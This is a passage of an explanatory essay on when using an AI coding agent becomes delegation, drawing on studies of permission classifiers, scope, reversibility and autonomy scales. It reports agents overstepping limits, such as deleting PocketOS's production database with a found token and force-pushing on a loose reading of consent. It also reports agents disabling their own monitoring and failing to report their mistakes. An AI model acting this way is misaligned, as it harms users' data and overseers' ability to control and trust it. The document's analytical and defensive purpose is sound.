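The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own prose, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly agreed. It doesn't receive the results of earlier actions either, mainly to keep out hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages. Without those results, when an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

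When an agent starts a helper, the helper receives the main agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so everything in the instruction looks authorized to it. Anthropic checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the task is still recognizable as that agent's choice.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions, or about 40, and let through 17% of the 52 cases, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

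In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. When one user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to the code, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

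The company behind the code editor Cursor has built a similar reviewer. According to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, it checks whether the user's request justifies the action and becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can open files to see what a command would do. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, though that figure alone doesn't show how often it is right.

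The best evidence on what such checkers lack comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a hidden list of the objects the agent was allowed to change. Some requests named those objects, and others referred to one or more tickets, which are numbered entries in a work-tracking system. The table shows how many requests led an agent to propose at least one action outside the list.

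| How the request identified the objects | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| By one ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| By a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| By a range, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

The agents rarely overstepped when the request gave them no choice of target, but often did when it gave them a wide choice. Nobody was watching any of these runs, so the difference can't be due to how closely the agents were watched.

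The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Stronger models brought no real improvement, apparently because the checkers lacked the necessary information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Even if a checker can identify a file as a colleague's, it can't infer that the user wanted colleagues' files left alone.

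Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, saying, for example, that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project in a certain environment. The checkers now missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents ran all the tasks again with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

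The extra sentences came from the same hidden rules that defined the right answers, so the experiment shows what a perfectly stated limit can do, whereas a real user may forget the limit that turns out to matter. For the same reason, the miss rates under the original requests are better evidence about requests that leave out something important than about everyday use.

### Designing for discretion

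If discretion separates operating from delegating, a designer should worry less about how fast a person can react and more about which choices the instruction leaves open. The easiest remedy is a written limit. Yang and colleagues' sentences suggest that it should state whose things the agent may touch, in which environment, and in which part of the project.

But people aren't very good at writing limits in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules participants wrote blocked less overreach than when they approved each action or left the approvals to a model. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask me", which postponed the decision.

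Writing down a limit also doesn't enforce it. Many programmers keep standing instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in such files with the controls built into the program. An automatic classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators' judgments suggested an even lower figure. A control can block a command or a folder, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. When a control can enforce a rule, it is worth using, because Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips most permission prompts.

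An agent can also ask the user what to do. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but ambiguous, then challenge it or seek confirmation. An agent that asks "May I run this delete command?" is seeking approval for a choice it has already made, whereas asking "Do you mean only the branches on your own machine?" leaves the choice to the user. Too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating, but people seem to forgive them. Participants in a study by Mittal and colleagues rated the severity of unnecessary requests at 1.9 out of 5, against 4.2 for bypassing a security control, though only 14 to 17 people rated each failure.

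It helps to ask while the agent is still planning. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants now tells the agent not to write any code until they have agreed on the scope. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, a much higher share than for individual permission requests. A plan shows the choices that later commands only carry out, so a reader has more to disagree with.

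Narrow credentials limit the damage when the instruction and the questions both fail. A credential, such as a password or an access token, determines what an outside system will let the agent do. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch, but a credential that could create only read-only roles would have prevented it. Similarly, the classifier by default treats only the working folder and the project's own remote repositories as trusted, and the user has to add anything else, according to Anthropic's documentation.

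Authority should also expire. A person who lets an agent delete files during one cleanup hasn't agreed to deletions next month, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline more than a settled preference. Yet by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which allows almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but only until the user leaves it. A permission tied to a task would end when the task does. A fixed time limit is simpler, but it might cut the agent off halfway through.

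### The compiler objection

A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, makes thousands of choices that its user never sees. It chooses which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, what order to run instructions in, and which code to leave out because it has no effect. If discretion amounts to delegation, everyone who compiles a program has delegated, and so has everyone whose word processor chooses where to break a line. The view would then hardly distinguish agents from other software.

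Simplicity is a weak reason to exclude these jobs from delegation. Tomašev and colleagues exclude work that a subroutine could handle, but a modern compiler's work is far more complicated than many of the errands people give to agents. The fact that a compiler follows fixed rules is also a weak reason. Kasbah, the selling program of the 1990s, lowered its prices by a simple rule, and its owner had plainly delegated the sale.

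A better reply is that a choice is real only if the user would care about the outcome. This can be tested by showing the user two results that both fit the instruction and asking whether they mind which one they get. A programming language's definition determines what a program must do, and nearly all programmers are indifferent between two translations that do it equally well. But a user who asked for a branch cleanup would mind very much whether the agent deleted local copies or everybody's.

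Sometimes a programmer cares what the compiler chooses. Code that handles a password may overwrite it in memory after use so nobody can recover it. A compiler may remove that step because the program never reads the overwritten memory again. By this test, the compiler has made a real choice for that programmer. The remedy is the same as for an agent, which is to rule out the choice. Security programmers do this with special functions that prevent the compiler from removing the step.

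One problem with this reply is that it makes the line depend on what the user cares about as well as on the instruction, so the same words to the same system can be operating for one person and delegating for another. People also find out late what they care about. A manager may be indifferent between two paper suppliers until a newspaper reports how one of them treats its workers. Falcone and Castelfranchi concede that no instruction to an autonomous agent is completely closed, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its actions.

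Knight Capital's router is a harder case for the discretion view. The router had no real choices to make, so on this view nobody had delegated anything to it, yet nobody at Knight had chosen its 4 million trades either. A defender can fairly call this a malfunction rather than a delegation, but that means a system can need someone to watch it even when a person is only operating it.

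## The view that reversibility draws the line

On the reversibility view, a person keeps control of a result as long as they can undo it, and delegates a decision if the result becomes permanent before they have judged it. A programmer who lets an agent spend an hour on a disposable copy of the code has not yet delegated any decision about the real program. If the agent publishes the new version to customers during that hour, the programmer has delegated the decision to publish.

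The reversibility view fits the Knight Capital case better than the discretion view does. The router had no choices to make, but each of its trades bound Knight to another party, and Knight could not simply reverse them.

### Why late review might be enough

The main argument for this view is that completely reversing an action leaves things as they would have been if someone had refused it in advance. So if the power to refuse counts as control, the power to reverse should count too.

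Reviewing an action afterward may even work better than approving it beforehand. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people find it much easier to check what an action did than to work out from the code what it will do. Someone asked to approve a command that renames 400 photos has to predict the result, but afterward they can open the folder and look. The agent's speed also matters less if its actions can be undone. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. No one could have judged those deletions one by one, but a good backup would let the owner reverse them all.

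For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", restricting the agent so that its worst possible mistake is one the user can accept. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account.

The view has to account for irreversible actions that people take themselves. Someone who writes an email and presses "send" has only a short time to take it back, yet they are plainly operating the mail program. Defenders of the view answer that the sender decided before the action became permanent. A person can do that by approving an action in advance or by reviewing it while they can still reverse it.

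### What undoing has to restore

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool use, explains that in the theory of automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Whether an action counts as reversible then depends on what the state includes. Restoring a deleted file exactly doesn't help a colleague who needed it for a meeting while it was gone.

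Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent concerned can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

When an action can't be exactly reversed, a person may still be able to compensate for it, as a shop does with a refund. Waghmare and Sufi put compensation in a separate class because the person has to accept some remaining difference. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes instructions in plain language, gives the example of a cloud service that lets a customer undo an action but not the payment for it.

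Restoration also takes time and money. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. Editors can redo an edit, but they can't redo months of work in the few weeks before a release.

Some effects on other people can't be undone. Deleting a message from a chat doesn't make its readers forget it. After a trade settles, the seller can get the shares back only by buying them at the new price from someone willing to sell. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running across sessions, notes that payments and sent messages often can't literally be undone because the agent does not own them.

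Restoring the agent itself is much easier than undoing its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's accumulated information, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the world, which the program can reverse only in part. Restoring one without the other can make things worse. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

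### The undo window

The *undo window* is the period after an action during which someone can still undo its effects. A person controls the result through late review only if

time to detect + time to restore < undo window

Time to detect is the time between the action and someone realizing it was a mistake. The table applies the condition to a service that keeps deleted files for 30 days and a mail program that lets the sender recall a message for 30 seconds.

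| Action | Time to detect | Time to restore | Undo window | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a file that its owner opens daily | Up to 1 day | 1 hour | 30 days | Yes |
| An agent deletes a file that its owner opens every 90 days | Up to 90 days | 1 hour | 30 days | About one time in three |
| A person sends an email and spots the wrong address | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes |
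| An agent sends an email while its user is at lunch | 1 hour | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | No |

The two files have the same backup, but the owner has much less control over the second. If the agent deletes it at a random moment, the chance that the owner will look for it within 30 days is 30/90, or one in three.

An email recall button helps someone who has just pressed "send" and is still looking at the screen, but it is almost useless to someone who has left an agent in charge of their mail. To keep control of what the agent sends, that person would need either a delay long enough for them to return from lunch or a request for approval before an email goes out.

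An undo window can also close in stages. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 and monthly backups for 89, according to its help page *Backups*. Suppose a customer has turned on all three schedules and an agent corrupts some records. If the customer notices after two days, they can restore a daily copy and lose at most a day of good work from before the damage. After ten days, every surviving daily copy contains the damage, so they must use a weekly copy and may lose up to seven days of good work. After 40 days, only a monthly copy predates the damage, and they may lose up to 30 days. Work done since the damage is also at risk unless someone can separate it from the corrupted records.

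### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume on the cloud platform Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, without realizing that it also permitted deletions.

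The deletion took nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that Crane was watching from a computer at the time but realized something was wrong only when text messages arrived about systems going down.

Railway already let customers undo this kind of deletion, but only if they made it through the company's website. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent instead used the API, the channel through which programs send commands, where deletion was immediate. At least one customer had run into this before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that disappeared on April 13, a Railway employee told that customer that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

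Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Recent customers were missing from the restored database, though they were still paying for PocketOS.

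However, the data still existed in Railway's separate disaster backups. Good Morning America (2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. For more than 30 hours before that, Railway had been unable to tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Railway could reverse the deletion, but Crane could not restore the data without Railway's help, which fails the second of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements. Whether a person has kept control depends on their own ability to undo the action, and a rescue by someone else is closer to luck. The rental firms had also lost their Saturday, which the recovery could not undo.

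Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

### File damage in 290 reports

PocketOS got its data back, but many others have not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compiles 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a working attack, and the rest described weaknesses.

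Among cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 31% were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. In the other 40%, the user permanently lost some or all of what the agent had damaged, or the agent had leaked information that nobody could make secret again. These shares probably overstate the danger, since people are more likely to write about a serious loss than about a file they quickly restored.

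Where the reports showed when users became aware of the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Many of the permanent losses therefore probably happened because the user had nothing to restore from, and noticing sooner would not have helped. Most of the users who never noticed had their passwords and keys stolen silently, and security researchers reported the thefts.

The agents noticed mistakes less often. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so a person who relies on late review can't count on the agent to report its own mistakes.

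### Ways to make actions reversible

**Version control** can restore an earlier version of a file with a single command. It doesn't protect work the programmer hasn't saved to it, files outside the project, or files it is set to ignore, which often include secrets and very large files. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% of cases involved harm outside the project. An agent can also delete the saved history, which is stored in an ordinary folder.

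Snapshots record a whole disk, folder or database at one moment, so restoring one can erase work that other people did afterward. Waghmare and Sufi tested a case in which an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change. Restoring the snapshot brought back the original text but erased the later change. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current file. It preserved the later change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to sort out.

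**Staging** holds changes in a waiting area until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stages everything an agent writes. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. After each command, Claude Code received a list of the files that had changed. It recognized and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it treated the damage as normal, but staging preserved the original files until the user decided whether to accept the changes. The experiment did not test whether a real user would have caught the damage in those three tasks.

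Users also need to see clearly whether a change has only been staged. In May 2026 a Railway customer, danniel-porto (2026), reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* a deletion that had apparently never happened. An automated reply pointed out that the deletion had only been staged and that the customer's own screenshots showed it as discarded.

Staging files can't help once an agent has read a secret or sent data over the network, so YoloFS asks the user before letting an agent read files in sensitive places.

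Delayed sending and deletion create a window for undoing them. As PocketOS found, a delay protects only the routes that have it. It also doesn't help if nobody checks before it ends.

**Compensating transactions** come from 1980s database research. A designer splits a long job into steps and gives each one a counter-step. If the job fails partway, the system runs the counter-steps in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel, and finds that the conference is full, would cancel the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* describes two versions for AI agents. SagaLLM generates the counter-steps while it plans the job, and STRATUS has a separate "undo agent" that works back through a list of completed actions. Neither can recover a cancellation fee that the airline refuses to refund.

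These methods are still uncommon in research on long-running agents. Of 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

Undoing the damage may also leave its cause in place. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault was in a plan, a task description or a rule about when to stop, which a restored agent would have followed again. The exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on the model's judgments.

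### When reversible steps add up

A job can be irreversible even if each of its steps is reversible. Suppose an agent needs disk space. It moves a folder to the trash, where anyone can recover it for 30 days, then shortens the trash's retention period to one day, a setting anyone can change back. The next night, the system empties the trash on schedule, and the folder is lost. Someone who checked the agent's two steps individually would have judged both reversible.

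Information can leak in a similar way. Reading a customer list doesn't change anything, and opening a web page usually doesn't either. But an agent that has read the list can put a customer's name into the web address it requests, which gives the name to the site's owner.

Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that tracks such sequences. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs that included 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule requiring approval before every write would have paused 18 of those actions for approval, and the guard would have paused all 29. It would have paused the other 11 only because it treats a web visit as a possible leak.

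*NaSh* proposes that every service state how long a caller can undo an action, and that a chain of calls take on the earliest deadline in it. A job that deletes a file with a 30-day backup and sends an email with a 30-second recall would then have an undo window of 30 seconds. After that, the user could still recover the file but not reverse the whole job.

### Approval before, review after

If reversibility separates operating from delegating, an agent should ask before taking an action that no one can undo. It can otherwise carry on, and the person should review the result while it can still be undone. Tomašev and colleagues draw the same distinction when they call for stricter limits on sending an external email than on drafting one. A designer can often split a task just before the irreversible step, so that the agent drafts the email freely but stops before sending it.

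The July 2026 study *Assistant or Actor?* suggests that users want something like this. Twenty computer science undergraduates used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. For each task, they rated their trust and their wish to approve the action first, both from 1 to 5. Emailing a professor averaged 3.10 for trust and 4.65 for approval. The other four tasks averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 for trust and between 2.40 and 2.85 for approval.

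High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. The researchers considered the email a moderate-stakes task. The wish for approval was lowest for the highest-stakes task, which was to identify the right version of an assignment to submit. In that task, the agent only named the file, and the student could check it before using it.

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk of the email task. One had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still expected it to pause first. The researchers use the term *delegation regret* for cases like these, in which a user accepts that the agent did the job well but regrets that it acted without authorization.

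The study can't show that irreversibility caused the reaction. The email was also visible to an outsider, and a clumsy message to a professor is more embarrassing than a wrong file name. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to vary these features separately to tell which one mattered.

An agent that asks only before irreversible actions should interrupt rarely if such actions are as rare as Anthropic estimates (0.8%). But someone has to classify the actions first. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. About 62% only read information, and of the 203 others, 115 went into the least reversible class. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 matched, and 67 of the new ratings were more cautious. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could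 reverse it.

Classifying actions may not save the user much work on its own. In 1,209 runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the simple rule about writes. Zhong and colleagues had more success by making actions reversible. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.9 times per task on its own and 0.4 times with YoloFS, because YoloFS let it change project files without asking. A designer who wants fewer approval requests should therefore first look for actions to delay or stage.

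### Reversible, but still wrong

An agent may have no right to do something even if its user can easily undo it. In the student study, the agent saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 students said this surprised them, though deleting the file would take only a second. Similarly, someone who borrows a neighbor's car without asking and returns it with a full tank has undone nearly everything, but the neighbor may still be angry.

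A defender can reply that reversibility determines who controls the outcome, while scope determines what the agent may do. That distinction is fair, but it means the view can't replace limits on scope. Even if every action could be undone perfectly, the user would still need to tell the agent which files are off limits.

A reversible action may also go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Nobody changed the name back, although anyone with access could have.

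The undo window condition covers this case, because no window is long enough if nobody ever detects the mistake. The user has then delegated the action, even if it would have been easy to reverse. To avoid this, the user needs a complete list of what the agent changed and a habit of reading it before the window closes. Late review therefore still depends on attention, but it gives the user days to check the agent's work, while the attention view may allow only seconds.

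The view is hardest to apply when undoing an action takes more and more work over time. Suppose an agent reorganizes a company's customer records on Monday, and the old arrangement remains in a backup for a year. On Monday afternoon, the manager can restore it in ten minutes. By Friday, colleagues have added 200 entries that someone would have to move by hand. By summer, three departments have built their reports on the new arrangement, and restoring the old one would take weeks. The backup still works, but at some point it stopped being practical for the manager to reverse the change, and it is hard to say exactly when.

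## The view that there are only degrees

Attention, discretion and reversibility all vary by degree. A supervisor may have a 90% chance of catching a bad action, every instruction leaves something undecided, and a company's old customer records get harder to restore each day. On the degrees view, nobody has found an exact line between operating and delegating because there isn't one. The two words name the ends of a range, like "short" and "tall", which people use without trouble although nobody can say at what height tall begins.

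Suppose a programmer approves every command that an agent proposes. The agent is then allowed to run a command if the programmer hasn't answered within an hour. This changes very little for a programmer who is at their desk. The time limit is then cut to 59 minutes, then 58, and so on down to a hundredth of a second, when nobody could answer. By then the programmer has clearly delegated the commands, but no single cut made the difference. A defender of the attention view would draw the line at the programmer's reaction time, but that varies from one occasion to the next.

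The same argument applies to discretion if we remove one detail at a time from an instruction, and to reversibility if we raise the cost of a restore one dollar at a time. Even if each measure had a sharp line, the three can vary independently, so someone would still have to combine three answers into one.

Researchers who study people and machines moved away from an either/or view decades ago. Endsley and Kaber explained in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) that designers had traditionally given each task to either the human or the machine, but that interest had then turned to intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved.

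### The ten levels of 1978

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were not yet possible, so the practical question was how a person and a computer could divide the work. In one system being developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could record a routine for unscrewing a nut, start it with one button, and take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

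The ten levels usually appear in a shortened form:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
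8. The computer acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The steps on the scale are not equally large. Moving from level 2 to level 3 only shortens the list of options the system offers. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the user doesn't respond, because a level 5 system does nothing and a level 6 system goes ahead. This looks like a difference in kind, and it is probably the best place on the scale to look for a line between operating a tool and delegating to an agent.

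But a person at level 6 can have more control than a person at level 5. The charity manager whose purchasing agent waits a day for objections is at level 6, but she reads every order. Someone at level 5 who clicks "approve" without reading would let a bad order through. The step from level 5 to level 6 is a real difference in the software, but it doesn't reliably show who is in control.

### Four scales instead of one

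Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided what a machine can do into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can range from manual to automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree. A smoke alarm gathers and analyzes information automatically, but whoever hears it has to choose an action and carry it out. A power drill performs only the last function. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine.

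The four scales can describe the charity manager's arrangement without calling all of it operating or all of it delegating. The agent performs the first three functions, and the manager can veto the last.

This detail makes systems harder to compare. If one machine does all the analysis and none of the action, and another does a little of both, no rule establishes which is more autonomous. Someone would have to decide how to weigh analysis against action.

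### Five roles for the user

In 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published a five-level scale made for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, of the University of Washington, based the levels on the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help. The agent carries out nothing it suggests without approval. |
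| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks, changes the agent's work and can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan, gives preferences, pauses the agent and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over or edit directly. |
| 4 | Approver | Can state beforehand which actions need approval. Supplies passwords, resolves other blockages and accepts or refuses consequential actions. |
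| 5 | Observer | Reads a log of the agent's activity and can shut it down. |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the differences between levels with a single agent, using the same model and tools at each level, that is asked for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user opens a web browser and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user assigns the reading to the agent and does the data analysis themselves. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with its own charts.

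The middle levels differ in less visible ways. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a casual, bulleted format and asks the user to confirm it. Both agents ask a question, but the level 4 agent has already made the choice, so a question in the interface is weak evidence of how much the user decides.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They argue that this is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They also separate autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that processes thousands of sums in the background has a lot of autonomy, even if its only tool is a calculator.

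This claim matters for policy because it means better models don't force anyone to accept less supervision. Claude Code users, for example, can leave auto-approve off. But capability does affect how much output is lost to supervision. If an agent can do a day's work in an hour, requiring it to wait for a person at every step loses much more output than it would with a slower agent.

The proposed use for the levels is the *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would cover one set of technical specifications in one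 environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding, say, a tool that can change a database.

Certificates could help evaluators decide what to test. Evaluators might focus on long-term planning for an agent at level 4 or 5, and on when and how the agent asks for help for one at level 2 or 3. Certificates could also help developers combine agents, since a group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions and a group of only level 5 agents might be difficult to steer or audit.

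Feng and colleagues suggest assigning levels through an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a target score, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more direct help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. But a clumsy agent that never asks permission and often deletes the wrong file would get a low level because it needs a lot of help to succeed, even though nothing in its design makes it wait for anyone. The test therefore ends up measuring capability. For a certificate meant to limit risk, evaluators would also need to check what the agent does when nobody intervenes.

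Feng and colleagues themselves point out that the top two levels can be about equally risky. For example, a level 5 agent might be able to earn money on its own, while a level 4 agent needs one easy approval first. If the user simply gives the approval, the outcome is the same.

### The coding agent on three scales

The table places the four settings of the coding agent on all three scales. Some of the entries are debatable. For instance, a programmer who only answers yes or no to proposed edits is closer to an approver than to a collaborator.

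| Setting | Ten levels | Gathering and analyzing | Choosing | Carrying out | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | 5 | Mostly the programmer | Agent suggests, programmer decides | Programmer, with a keystroke | Operator |
| Approved edits | 5 | Mostly the agent | Agent suggests, programmer decides | Agent, after approval | Collaborator |
| An hour alone | 7 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Approver |
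| Overnight, with the right to publish | 7 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Approver by design, observer in practice |

Line completion and approved edits are at the same level on the ten-level scale, because in both cases the system proposes one thing and the programmer accepts or refuses it. They differ on the four functions, because with approved edits the agent has taken over most of the work of understanding the code.

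The last two settings look almost identical on every scale, but only the overnight agent can send a mistake to customers. None of the scales directly measures how far the effects spread or whether anyone can undo them.

The overnight agent also shows a limit of defining autonomy by an agent's design. If it lacks a password, it stops and asks, which makes its user an approver even though the user is asleep. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the agent's level of autonomy is the same whether the user is at the desk or in bed, but on the attention view this difference is the one that matters.

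### What one number hides

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, concluded in a 2012 report that levels of autonomy were not much help to designers. It recommended that the department stop arguing over how to define them and that designers instead state which decisions belong to the person, which belong to the machine, and how that division changes during a mission. The overnight agent, for example, may spend seven hours editing files that the programmer can restore and one minute publishing them. A single level for the whole night would not show which minute needs attention.

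Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) made a related criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which lists the idea that autonomy is a single quantity as one of the myths. They distinguish a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom from outside control. A coding agent that could fix a bug unaided but has to ask before every command has plenty of ability and little freedom, so an average of the two would describe neither.

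Several airlines defined strict levels of cockpit automation and later gave them up, according to a US aviation report cited in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The airlines found that the levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", since pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on separately and in different combinations. They changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Jamieson also attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

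An attempt to apply levels to nuclear power plants went no better. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic control-room scenarios as high or low in automation, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification from technical records, counting how many controllers, safety devices and automatic programs were active, for how long, and how often people had to step in. Different formulas gave different rankings, none matched the experts' judgment, and almost any classification was possible.

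These criticisms of single-number measures weaken the most convenient form of the degrees view, in which every system has a place on one scale and a regulator only has to look up its level. They don't bring back a sharp line between tools and agents. If anything, they make one less likely, because a boundary is even harder to draw across several quantities than along one.

### Is there a step in the scale?

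If there are only degrees, the effects of automation should change gradually as a machine takes on more. A sudden change at one point would be evidence of a dividing line. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, and counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a function or took on a later function.

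People with more automation generally performed better and had less to do while it worked. When it failed, they performed worse and tended to be less aware of what was going on. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The 2014 analysis measured it with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 during routine operation and −0.34 after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand.

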